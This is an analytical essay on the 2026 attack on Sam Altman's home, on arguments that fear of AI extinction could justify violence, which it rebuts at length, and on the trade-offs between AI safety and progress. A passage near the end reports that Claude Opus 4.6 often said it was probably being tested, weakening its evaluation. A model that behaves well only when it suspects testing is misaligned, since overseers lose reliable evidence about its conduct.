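Moreno-Gama had some contact with two groups that campaign against advanced AI. PauseAI, which wants a halt to frontier AI, says in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he joined its public Discord forum about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. The group told reporters that he never had a role in the organization and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous". He also joined the forum of Stop AI, a smaller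 group whose founders had left PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in peaceful protests. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that, according to Stop AI, he asked whether it would ban him for speaking about violence and stopped posting when told yes.

Both groups condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the 2023 pause letter. Its president called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

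Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a cofounder of Stop AI was threatening to murder people at its offices. He had disappeared after a dispute within the group in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI said at the time, in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, that it had taken steps to warn security staff at the major AI companies.

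### The critics' syllogism

The critics' argument, in its simplest form, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The people building advanced AI will kill everyone unless someone stops them.
2. Anyone may use force to stop people from killing others.
3. Therefore, anyone may use force against the people building advanced AI.

Few people who make this argument want anyone to act on it. They find its conclusion absurd. Some infer that AI can't be so dangerous, and others that believers are insincere or cowardly because they don't act on that conclusion. Mowshowitz collected many examples after the attack, including one person who told believers to have the courage of their convictions or be quiet.

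Jordan Schachtel makes a utilitarian version of this argument in Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*. Utilitarians judge an act by its total effect on well-being, so they can justify more extreme acts to prevent greater harms. Schachtel argues that a consistent utilitarian would reach alarming conclusions from even a modest chance of extinction, and that the movement has therefore built an ideology with "no logical ceiling on justified action." He accepts that its leaders sound sincere when they condemn violence, but he thinks none of them has said what a believer should do if coalitions and elections fail to stop the companies.

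Mowshowitz describes another charge, that believers reject violence only because they think it would fail, not because they think it is wrong, and would presumably accept it if they thought it would succeed.

The syllogism is weakest in its premise about defending others. Without conditions, that premise would allow a pedestrian to shoot a driver who looked drunk. The law and ordinary morality require that the threat be imminent, that nothing milder would stop it, and that the force be proportionate. Many philosophers also require a reasonable chance of success. Shooting a gunman who is about to fire into a crowd can meet all these conditions, but attacking an executive because his company might build something lethal in a few years meets hardly any of them. The executive, unlike the gunman, isn't trying to kill anyone, and most people who fear extinction from AI think it is far from certain.

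A strict utilitarian has no separate rule about immediate threats, so Schachtel's version avoids some of these objections. But it works only if violence would reduce the danger.

### Whether an attack could stop AI

Nate Soares made this point in a line that Mowshowitz quotes: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Yudkowsky thinks violence is a bad strategy mostly because the industry replaces people so easily. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he imagines Demis Hassabis changing his mind and trying to shut down Google DeepMind. Google would fire and replace him. If Google's founders shut down its AI research themselves, the researchers would move to other companies. An outside attacker seems unlikely to achieve more than the people in charge could.

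He contrasts AI with causes in which partial success still does some good. Campaigners who prevent one coal plant leave the world a little cooler, and opponents of abortion who get one state to ban it may prevent a thousand abortions a year. But if a superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone, stopping one company gains at most a little time unless the others stop too.

Violence could also make extinction more likely. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a post written before the attack, lists many ways this might happen. Governments might treat AI safety as a security threat and move decisions into classified meetings. Labs might cancel outside audits and suspect any employee who raised concerns. China does not tolerate private political violence and might refuse to deal with a movement associated with it, which would make a treaty less likely. The post also predicts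 that frightened executives would speed up their work, but it seems more likely that they would hire more guards.

One attack that hurt nobody can't test most of these predictions, but it did disrupt the movement's work. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's separate American organization, was traveling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. She told Goldman that she then had to switch between that work and questions about a man she had "no reason to think" had much to do with her group.

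In *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo*, an online discussion from before the attack, one participant argued that none of this should matter to the most pessimistic believers, because if extinction is otherwise certain, side effects are no worse than the alternative and any act with some chance of success is worth trying. But if an attack could succeed, extinction isn't certain, and peaceful efforts might succeed too. Suppose someone gives a treaty a 5% chance of saving humanity and sees no other hope. If an attack had a 0.1% chance of stopping AI but reduced the treaty's chance to 4.5%, the overall chance of survival would fall from 5% to about 4.6%.

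The claim that others would carry on depends on the current state of the industry, which could change. If only one laboratory could build superintelligence, and nobody else would catch up for decades, stopping it would matter a great deal. But a government could regulate one laboratory much more easily than a worldwide industry, so private force would be even less necessary. The case would be harder if the government refused to act or ran the laboratory itself, because an objection to violence would then have to rest on more than whether violence works.

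### Whether it would be wrong even if it worked

Mowshowitz holds that violence against AI developers "would be immoral even if it were effective." He rejects the charge that the movement's restraint is merely strategic. He argues that people dwell on whether violence would work because that, unlike its immorality, isn't obvious, and that it is unfair to infer they would approve of violence if it worked. The campaign group PauseAI also answers the charge directly in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, which calls the attacks "morally wrong."

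The charge does fit the way Yudkowsky argues. He relies on the claim that violence would fail, and not on the good morals of people who fear extinction, because some readers would find an appeal to morals unconvincing. But choosing an argument for a skeptical audience doesn't mean he would endorse violence if it could succeed.

Mowshowitz's own rule is harder to defend, because he allows no exceptions apart from the state's enforcement of the law. Readers replied that rebellion against a corrupt state also requires violence, and most people admire the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944. These examples don't contradict the narrower rule that private violence is wrong where people can still change policy by speaking, voting, suing and organizing. AI's critics in the United States can do all of these things, even after a political defeat. So people who fail to get a moratorium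 through Congress have no more right to firebomb a house than people who fail to get a tax cut.

This answers Schachtel's question about what believers should do if persuasion fails. They should keep trying to persuade, even if they expect to fail and die as a result. Many people find that answer unsatisfying, but a desperate situation may have no remedy that is both permissible and effective.

The moral reply is hardest to defend in a hypothetical case where a single killing would certainly save all 8 billion people, since many moral constraints no longer hold at such stakes. But no real person is in that position. Anyone who thinks they are would have to be right about the danger, the timing, the effect of the killing and the lack of alternatives, even though nearly everyone who shares their fears disagrees. Under the unilateralist's curse, the person who acts is likely to be the one who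 is most mistaken. A firm rule against acting on such a belief would prevent far more pointless killings than useful ones.

### Who gets to judge

One critic whom Mowshowitz quotes argues that people who would accept military strikes to stop superintelligence can object to smaller acts of violence only on the grounds that they are less effective. But they can also object to letting any individual who feels sure enough decide to use force. A treaty backed by state force leaves that decision to public bodies with known rules.

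The same reasoning therefore works equally well for the other side. An accelerationist might believe that AI will cure diseases that kill millions of people a year, that campaigners who delay it are killing those patients, and that anyone may use force to stop them. According to Mowshowitz, some accelerationists have made threats on roughly this reasoning. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, said around the time of the attack that an investor had called for violence against him. Each side thinks the other's first premise is false, but an attacker needs to believe only his own. Courts and legislatures exist partly so that people can settle such deep disagreements without violence.

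This objection would hold even if violence could stop AI. But it depends on the state settling disputes by rules, so it would be much weaker under a dictatorship that was building superintelligence and jailing everyone who protested.

### Reasoning backwards from a bad conclusion

Some critics go further and argue that AI can't threaten everyone's lives, because a person who believed it did might turn violent. Yudkowsky calls this an appeal to consequences, the fallacy of judging a claim false because believing it would have bad results. Whether a superintelligence could kill everyone depends on its abilities and goals, not on what a frightened person might do about it. He compares the fear of AI with the fear, in 1945, that if every country got nuclear weapons, some would eventually use them. People who believed this worked for a system to stop the weapons from spreading. They didn't attack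 the owners of uranium mines to prove they were serious, and their restraint was no evidence that the weapons were harmless.

This reply holds whatever the facts are, because it is a point of logic. But it establishes very little, since a claim that someone could misuse may still be false for other reasons. Critics can argue more carefully that if valid reasoning leads to a monstrous conclusion, at least one premise must be wrong. That is true, but it doesn't tell them which one. The premise that anyone may use force unconditionally is already false in the case of the drunk driver, so critics who want to reject the forecast about AI have to argue against it separately.

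### Abortion and animal experiments

People have made the same argument about abortion for decades. Tens of millions of Americans believe that abortion kills a human being, and if defending others justified force without any other conditions, that belief would justify attacking doctors. Paul Hill, a former minister, made this argument, and in 1994 he shot dead a doctor and the doctor's escort outside a Florida clinic. Leading anti-abortion groups condemned him. Attackers have murdered at least 11 people in the United States over abortion since 1993, but almost everyone who holds the belief has never attacked anybody, and few people conclude that they don't mean it. Abortion's opponents also have a stronger case than AI's critics that the threat is immediate, because the deaths they object to are happening now.

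In *Aftershocks* (2011), the economists Mireille Jacobson and Heather Royer studied whether such attacks reduce abortions, using records of more than 300 acts of extreme violence against providers between 1973 and 2003 and data on clinics, abortions and births. Abortion services fell in the targeted areas, but the overall effect was much smaller once the economists accounted for women who traveled elsewhere. AI work would probably move even more easily, because a patient has to reach a clinic in person, while people can use a model trained on another continent.

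The murders also provoked a political reaction. In 1994, the year after the first killing of a doctor, Congress made it a federal crime to threaten or obstruct people at clinics. Abortion's opponents won their greatest victory in the Supreme Court, which ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022.

Intimidation achieved more in some disputes over animal experiments. In 2004, Cambridge University gave up plans for a primate research center, partly because of the cost of protecting it from activists. But when a campaign of harassment drove banks and insurers away from Huntingdon Life Sciences, an animal-testing company, the British government provided banking and insurance itself. Parliament created new offenses, courts jailed the leading activists, and the company survived. The number of procedures on animals in Britain rose from about 2.7 million in 2000 to about 4.1 million in 2013,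 largely because scientists were breeding more genetically modified mice. A government that sees AI as vital to its security would have stronger reasons to protect the labs than Britain had to protect one testing company.

### Evidence on whether violence advances a cause

Yudkowsky writes that statistics favor movements with nonviolent doctrines, but he gives no figures. The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to size. People join a march far more readily than a guerrilla army, and the average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, roughly four times as many as the average violent one. Large movements are also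 more likely to win over soldiers and officials.

These campaigns were very different from the one against AI. They all had at least 1,000 participants and wanted to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Supporters of an AI treaty want a change of policy, and a lone attacker isn't a campaign. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful since the study. Chenoweth later found that fewer than 34% of them succeeded in the 2010s, although only about 8% of violent ones did.

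Other scholars suspect selection bias. Peaceful movements that collapse early may never grow large enough for researchers to count, which would make nonviolence look more successful than it is. Organizers may also take up arms mainly where peaceful protest has no chance, so violent campaigns would face worse odds from the start. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to adjust for this by accounting for how powerful and repressive each government was, but no dataset records everything organizers know about their chances. Many campaigns that Chenoweth and Stephan classed as nonviolent also involved some rioting. In 2018, Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley reported that riots were associated with political liberalization in a sample of 103 nondemocracies.

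Max Abrahms's *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) offers a closer comparison for small groups with particular demands. It examined 28 groups that the United States had designated as terrorist organizations and found that they had achieved 3 of their 42 policy aims, or about 7%. Many of those aims were very ambitious, so peaceful groups might have failed too.

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied protest in a democracy, the setting that matters most for AI, by examining Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5%. The effect of violent protests was harder to isolate, because riots may break out in places where politics is already changing. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed the murder of Martin Luther King Jr. Rain kept people indoors but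 presumably did not otherwise affect how they voted in November, so differences in voting between wetter and drier places should reflect the riots. He estimated that the violence moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9% and probably decided the election for Richard Nixon.

That range is wide and comes from a single election. Another riot seems to have had the opposite effect. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands compared votes on ballot measures before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, and found that support for spending on public schools rose among both Black and white voters. Both episodes involved many people with a grievance the public already knew about. A single firebombing over a danger many voters have barely considered might be less likely to win sympathy.

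Experiments can rule out selection bias because researchers randomly assign which kind of protest each person reads about. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six such experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), on causes including animal rights and opposition to abortion. In all six, more extreme tactics reduced support for the movement, and in five they also reduced support for its central aim. But in 2022, Willer, Feinberg and Brent Simpson found in two experiments with 2,772 participants that radical tactics by one animal rights or climate group increased support for a moderate group in the same movement.

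This second finding matters because movements often "produce a radical flank", as one person told KRDO after the attack. But the moderate group benefits from the contrast with the radical one only if people can tell the two apart, and after the April attack, some commentators called the suspect a "PauseAI activist". All these experiments also measure what people say just after reading a short description, which may poorly predict how a legislature would vote a year later.

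A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* also suspects publication bias, because no scholar wants to write the paper showing that violent protest works. The findings on riots, Los Angeles and radical flanks suggest that researchers can publish such results, though some bias may remain. Another commenter, who had reviewed the literature, was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but gave only a 40% chance that violent ones backfire. That seems fair, since the evidence that violence fails is stronger than the evidence that it backfires, though neither comes from cases much like AI.

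### Whether warnings of extinction incite violence

Even if believing in the danger commits nobody to violence, constantly hearing about the danger may push an occasional person toward violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize young, anxious followers "even without explicit calls for violence." Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, makes a similar case in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026). She argues that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and may feel that ordinary ethical rules no longer apply, as followers of the Islamic State did. She holds the industry partly responsible because Altman, Musk and Anthropic have all given dire warnings.

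Her evidence also shows that the link is weak. She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. Almost none of those roughly 100 million adults have attacked anyone, so apocalyptic belief can't be enough to make a person violent. Her other main example is the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader feared AI. But the dead included a landlord and a border agent, and none of them was building AI. A frightening belief might still contribute to violence in the rare person who is already unstable or isolated. Here there is one suspect in custody, and his lawyer says he was psychotic, so nobody can tell how much the belief contributed.

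Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that it is easy to confuse people who want to destroy technology with those who want to regulate or pause it. He thinks dismissing their concerns can make people resentful and a few of them violent. In his account, the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to them. If he is right, telling people to stop talking about extinction could increase the danger.

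Some commentators have called for people to stop warning that AI could end humanity. One whom Mowshowitz quotes wrote that people who promote the idea were contributing to the violence and had to stop. American law doesn't require them to. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision, the government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A forecast that AI may kill everyone falls far short of that standard. Speakers' moral duties to one another are less clear.

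Mowshowitz distinguishes forecasts from accusations. He thinks people should feel free to state their p(doom), or to say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, if that is what they believe. But he thinks they should stop calling developers murderers or evil, or saying that the labs brought violence on themselves, even if they think it is true. The distinction makes sense because the syllogism depends on the premise that developers are killers whom others may resist by force. Calling them murderers supplies that premise, while a forecast describes what their work may cause. The distinction won't satisfy Abrams, who wants a narrative based on "facts and not fear", but her standard is hard to apply when people disagree about whether a 10% chance of extinction is a fact.

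Yudkowsky argues that a movement's leaders must ask their followers to behave but can't do much more. Any large enough audience will include some mentally ill people, and he doesn't think important speech should depend on what one of them might do. A reader of Mowshowitz's post objected that drunk drivers go to jail for deaths they never intended, because those deaths were foreseeable. Unlike drunk driving, which benefits nobody, a warning about a real danger might save lives. The comparison still supports a duty to take precautions. Someone quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attack, but argued that preventing radicalization "needs to be an active, ongoing effort."

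Some activist groups already try to prevent violence. Stop AI refused to let Moreno-Gama discuss violence on its forum, and it warned the AI companies about its own cofounder. PauseAI vets its volunteers. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, says that peaceful organizing gives frightened people "something other than violence to do". Nobody has measured whether such organizing calms more people than it alarms.

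Critics of the movement also have a duty not to goad believers into violence. Some accelerationists have taunted believers for not being violent, and Yudkowsky tells young readers to take the taunts as a sign that violence would help the other side. The taunts are weak evidence of that, since people also taunt strangers for fun. But telling a frightened 20-year-old that sincere belief requires violence comes closer to recommending it than telling him only that AI is dangerous.

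## What it means for safety and progress to conflict or support each other

The case for force depends partly on what safety costs the companies building AI, which is also part of the dispute over safety and progress. To see what the sides disagree about, suppose a company finishes training a model and then holds it back for eight weeks to test it.

### Trade-offs, independence and complements

Safety and progress can trade off, complement each other, or be independent, so that a change in one doesn't affect the other. The eight-week delay could be an example of any of these. If the company could otherwise have started selling the model immediately, the two trade off. If the company had to wait eight weeks for a new data center before it could serve customers, testing in the meantime wouldn't delay sales, and the two would be independent. If the tests revealed that the model sometimes deletes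 users' files, fixing this would make the model both safer and easier to sell, so the two would be complements.

Safety trades off against progress only when no resources are being wasted. If the company's testers often duplicate each other's work, organizing them better would give it more safety in the same eight weeks. New technology can also ease a trade-off, as when a better testing tool cuts the eight weeks to two.

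People often argue as if trade-offs and complements were opposites, but two things can be both. Let B be the benefits of AI if nothing goes badly wrong, and s the probability that nothing does. The expected value is then

V = s·B.

Extra benefits are worth more when s is high, and extra safety is worth more when B is large, so the two are complements in value. They can still trade off strictly in practice. Suppose a lab has a fixed staff, and s and B equal the shares of staff who work on safety and on capability. Everyone who moves to safety then leaves capability. With 10% of the staff on safety, V is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With 30% it is 0.21, and it peaks at 0.25 when the staff is evenly split. Nobody knows the real curves, but a lab can lose capability by moving people to safety and still create more value.

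### Who pays for the delay

Whether safety and progress conflict can also depend on whose gains and losses are counted. In a hypothetical case, an eight-week delay for safety testing costs a company $10 million a week in profit, or $80 million in total. Testing lowers the chance of a serious accident from 5% to 2%. An accident would cost the company $2 billion, so testing saves it $60 million on average, which is $20 million less than the delay costs.

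Now suppose an accident would also lead the government to ban similar models, which would cost the rest of the industry $20 billion. The tests save the other companies an average of $600 million, so the industry as a whole gains $580 million from the delay, even though the company that runs the tests loses money. In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, give this as one reason companies spend too little on preventing catastrophes. They describe reducing catastrophic risk as a public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it. Competition makes matters worse, and many employees of leading labs have told them they would rather move more slowly but feel trapped in a race.

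The industry's gain also depends on what other companies do. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without testing it, the ban may come anyway.

Whether safety and progress conflict also depends on the timescale. The eight-week delay brings only losses while it lasts, and any gain comes later. Over longer periods, a safety measure that once supported progress can come to conflict with it. Berger and Oehlsen cite the boards that approve research on human subjects, which governments set up after serious abuses but which now often delay low-risk studies for months. Similarly, an eight-week test might be worthwhile for the first model of its kind but a waste for the tenth, if the law still requires it once everyone knows how to prevent the accident.

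### Three meanings of progress

People in this dispute use "progress" to mean at least three things: AI capability (what the best systems can do), economic growth, and human welfare (how long and how well people live). The eight-week delay hardly slows capability, because the model already exists and the company's researchers can use it to build the next one. It slows growth a little, since customers have to wait. Whether it reduces welfare depends on what the customers would have done with the model and what harm the tests prevent.

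A cap on training compute does roughly the reverse. It slows capability gains immediately, while businesses and hospitals could go on for years finding new uses for the models they already have. The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" promised this kind of "AI summer".

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) moves between all three meanings. He writes that "growth is progress", calls intelligence the ultimate engine of progress, and concludes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. He reasons from capability to growth and from growth to welfare. Both steps have usually been right over the past two centuries, and Berger and Oehlsen largely agree with him about that history. But neither step always holds. Chlorofluorocarbons, an example Berger and Oehlsen use, added to growth because they sold well for decades, but they also damaged the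 ozone layer and put many people at risk of skin cancer. And delaying a model that mostly writes advertisements would cause few deaths.

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute to promote technological progress, instead takes human flourishing as the goal in *The overlooked virtues of a crowded world*, a chapter of his *Techno-Humanist Manifesto*. On that definition, safety is part of progress because accidental deaths reduce human flourishing. In *Draft for comment*, an early version of an essay on the philosophy of safety, he grants that drug trials slow the release of new drugs but thinks it would be wrong to call them opposed to pharmaceutical progress.

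He is right about drugs, but someone could accept all of this and still complain that testing slows AI capability. A reader of the draft also objected that safety isn't the goal of progress, just as a seatbelt isn't the goal of fast transportation. The reader added that safety has diminishing returns, and that people who talk as if every little bit helps end up with very expensive rules.

### The case for speed

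Accelerationists have a good argument that doesn't depend on redefining progress. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a quarter of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 15 million more deaths. That is about 0.19% of the 8 billion people now alive, so if we count only their lives, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.19 percentage points to be worthwhile. Andreessen goes further and calls the deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". By that reasoning, people who run drug trials are also murderers, because trials delay drugs that could save lives.

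He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create. If this holds for the company in the example, the delay that costs it $80 million costs society $4 billion, far more than the industry's gain of $580 million. So the public-good argument applies to speed as well as to safety. The $4 billion is probably too high, since people can use older models or a competitor's while they wait. But if it were right, the delay would be justified only if an accident would do more than about $133 billion of damage. A pandemic made with AI's help could easily do that much, but a bad software failure might not.

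US Vice President JD Vance expressed a similar view at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories (Washington Times, 2025). He also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed this warning. But Vance also told the summit that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", as *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) notes. Few advocates of testing favor excessive regulation either, so the disagreement is over how much regulation is excessive.

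Andreessen's firm was still promoting his manifesto in January 2026, when it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a 2023 conversation between him and his cofounder.

Mowshowitz's *The Dial of Progress* (2023) offers a political explanation for why intelligent people attack even modest caution about AI. He thinks some accelerationists believe the public can't debate policy in detail and can only turn a single dial, which sets how freely people may build anything, from houses to power stations. These accelerationists might agree that the ideal policy would be freedom everywhere with a narrow exception for extinction risk. But they expect any attempt at that exception to turn the whole dial down, producing rules that protect established companies and miss the real danger.

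Mowshowitz believes this is partly true, and he would turn the dial almost all the way up, even at some risk from AI. But he points out that Covid policy on masks and outdoor gatherings became more sensible because some people kept arguing over individual measures. If everyone who saw the details had kept quiet about them, the only choice left would have been where to set the dial.

### Safety that helps AI spread

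Berger and Oehlsen argue that safety and progress at their best reinforce each other. A catastrophe could end progress altogether, and a smaller accident can turn the public against a technology, as Three Mile Island did with nuclear power in the United States. Safety work can also improve the product directly. Much of the progress in self-driving cars has been in making them safer, because people want cars that don't crash. Progress can also improve safety. For example, cheap gene sequencing now lets scientists look for unknown viruses in sewage.

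*How profits can drive AI safety* argues mainly that safety helps a technology spread because people use what they trust. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, points out that after decades of safety work, passengers board airplanes about five billion times a year without a second thought. People do business online because of cybersecurity, which has become a $300 billion industry. He expects AI to follow the same path and runs a fund that invests in AI safety companies, so he stands to profit if he is right. But he concedes that markets alone are unlikely to deal with the most serious dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems. A customer will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files, but has little reason to pay extra for a tiny reduction in everyone's risk of death.

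Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a group that studies AI risks, made a political case in TIME in 2023 that governments could have progress, safety and democratic control together. They thought talk of a choice between progress and safety made people believe they disagreed more than they did. They proposed that governments fund good uses of existing AI and research on trustworthy AI, put oversight in public hands, and monitor new systems.

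People who think safety and progress are compatible can still disagree sharply about policy. In their fourth proposal, Bengio and Privitera suggest tracking AI chips worldwide and perhaps licensing the labs that train the next generation of models, partly because a temporary global pause might someday be necessary. Crawford also thinks safety and progress are compatible, but he rejects nearly all of this in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* (2024), an exchange with Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine. He favors thorough testing before release and monitoring afterwards, but he opposes licenses for chips or training runs, and any agency that must approve AI systems before release.

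His reason is that safety rules tend to grow. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, on his Roots of Progress blog, he complains that concern for safety has held back nuclear power and delayed lifesaving treatments. People who sincerely fear a technology often end up allied with companies that want to keep out competitors. He still urges other enthusiasts to take AI's risks seriously, partly for tactical reasons: the public is already worried, and if nobody offers a way to make AI safe while development continues, governments will adopt somebody else's plan.

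Crawford would probably be satisfied with the eight-week delay if the company chose it, but worried if a new agency could extend it indefinitely. Berger and Oehlsen are more pragmatic and accept that safety and progress sometimes conflict. Their organization funds work to speed up science, which could also make engineered pandemics more likely, so it devotes about 20% of that portfolio to projects that should improve biosecurity. They believe this is enough to offset the added risk.

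### Building the protective technologies first

Crawford also said, in his exchange with Collier, that "there is not a single dial of progress." This leads to another position, differential technological development, which holds that if people can influence which technologies arrive first, they can speed up protective ones and slow down dangerous ones. Nielsen (2024) traces the idea to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for defense and decentralization. Berger and Oehlsen quote his view that following the formula "maximize profit" will not automatically lead to the right directions.

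Steering could change what the eight weeks are for. If the model is very good at finding flaws in software, the company could give it to the maintainers of important programs during the delay so they can fix the flaws it finds. Attackers would then get the model only after the worst flaws were fixed. Other examples of steering are screening orders for synthetic DNA, ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne viruses, and faster ways to make vaccines. Many of these would be useful even if the feared attack never came. Collier recalls telling friends who worry about pandemics that the progress movement might pay for research on the lamps, because the economy loses so many working days to colds.

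It is hard to know what to speed up. Collier notes that Bostrom, in his 2002 paper, thought humanity might need to build advanced AI sooner to protect itself from self-replicating nanotechnology. Few people who worry about AI would give that advice now. Crawford takes this as a sign of how hard prediction is, and he complains that he hears far more praise for steering in general than analysis of particular fields. Without that analysis, he thinks, such praise turns into calls to slow down or stop.

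Some knowledge also can't be sorted into protective and dangerous kinds. Berger and Oehlsen quote Nielsen on quantum mechanics, which led to modern materials, medicine and computer chips but also to nuclear weapons. AI capability may be similar, since skill at finding flaws helps both defenders and attackers. And if the danger is a superintelligence that escapes human control, the protective technology would have to be a way of controlling it, and researchers may need to experiment on increasingly capable systems to develop one.

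### Why some want a halt

People who want a halt think this last problem can't be solved at the current pace. They argue that each advance in capability at the frontier brings an uncontrollable system closer, and that safety research isn't keeping up. They conclude that safety and progress do conflict there, and that safety has to take priority. Most of them don't oppose technology in general, and Collier says many people in her circle are "really temporarily embarrassed techno-optimists".

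Supporters of a halt also agree with Berger and Oehlsen that progress needs a baseline of safety. They disagree about whether companies can reach that baseline while continuing to build. If companies can't, then a halt sacrifices capability and growth now for long-term welfare, and its supporters can fairly say that they favor progress in that sense.

Yudkowsky thinks one company's restraint would achieve little, and Chris Painter, who works on preparing for human-level AI, agrees. In a February digest, Crawford (2026) quotes Painter, who doubts that a developer would accomplish anything by halting unless the government is likely to step in or nearly everyone else halts too.

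The accelerationists' argument is strongest against a long halt. At 15 million deaths a year, the thirty-year halt that Yudkowsky guessed might be needed would lead to 450 million deaths, equivalent to 5.6 percentage points of extinction risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would need to believe that the halt removed more than half of it. Someone who puts it at 1% couldn't justify the halt on these figures even if it eliminated the risk, though counting future generations could change that. The total is also too generous to the accelerationists, because it includes deaths that weaker, safer AI would prevent during the halt.

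In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai gives a reason to expect a long pause that doesn't depend on fear of an AI takeover. Treating AI systems decently may require understanding consciousness, and defending people against AI-powered manipulation may require answering long-open philosophical questions. He thinks people probably can't reduce at least one of these risks to an acceptable level without a pause of perhaps several decades. Testing a model for eight weeks, or even eight months, would do little to solve these problems.

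### When the first failure might be the last

Most evidence that safety and progress support each other comes from technologies whose early failures people survived. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued, as a general theory, that societies become safer by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them, and that a society that refuses to act until it knows the outcome keeps all its existing dangers. A commenter on *Draft for comment* recommended Wildavsky's theory to Crawford and planned to extend it to AI.

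Crawford largely agreed, but replied that nobody can learn from a mistake that ends humanity. The worse the risk, he argued, the more people need to analyze and plan carefully before they act.

Careful analysis can still be wrong. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, a planned American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its expert designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. Fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. Humanity could learn from the error because the explosion was not large enough to threaten human survival.

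A test of a dangerous AI may also reveal very little. Crawford's digest reports that the safety organization Apollo Research declined to formally assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo had seen no flagrant misbehavior, but the model said so often that it was probably being tested that its good behavior was weak evidence. More weeks of the same tests would not have helped much.

Crawford's essay allows a ban on research only if it is narrow or temporary. A narrow ban might cover experiments that make viruses deadlier, and a temporary one might last until scientists had agreed on safety procedures. This rule looks too weak for a technology that could kill everyone, because a narrow ban might leave open another route to the same disaster, and a temporary one might expire before anyone had solved the problem.

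Crawford comes closest to a direct answer in an online question session, preserved in *All of James Babcock's Comments + Replies*. Babcock asked him about a "hard takeoff", in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people. Crawford couldn't prove it wouldn't happen, but he thought it was highly speculative and well beyond anyone's ability to predict or control. He thought it more likely that AI would gradually take over the running of factories, power plants and financial markets, until some unforeseen situation caused a crash that made the Great Depression "look like a picnic."

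That crash would be terrible, but people could recover from it and redesign the systems, so learning from mistakes would still work. His answer on the hard takeoff is less satisfying. If a takeoff would kill everyone and nobody could control it once it began, being unable to predict it is at least as good a reason to stop beforehand as to turn to more likely problems. By February 2026 Crawford sounded more worried. Anthropic had published research suggesting that AI failures might look more like industrial accidents than like the relentless pursuit of a wrong goal. He replied that the accidents deserved more attention, but that the older fear was no less worrying, because AI was rapidly getting better at pursuing goals coherently.

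Crawford's rule may also permit more than it seems to. Scher and colleagues propose a ban that would last roughly until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. Such a ban is temporary in the same way as one that lasts until scientists agree on laboratory procedures. Crawford would still object to the chip tracking it requires, and he could doubt that the officials in charge would ever admit the condition had been met.

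## Economic models that weigh growth against extinction

When accelerationists count the deaths that a delay would cause, they leave out much of what people hope to gain from AI, because faster growth would also make people richer. Weighing higher incomes against a chance of extinction requires putting a price on life, which economists routinely do by looking at how much money people want in return for small increases in their own risk of dying. Several economists have applied this method to AI. Depending on their assumptions, the best policy ranges from accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction to shutting AI down at once.

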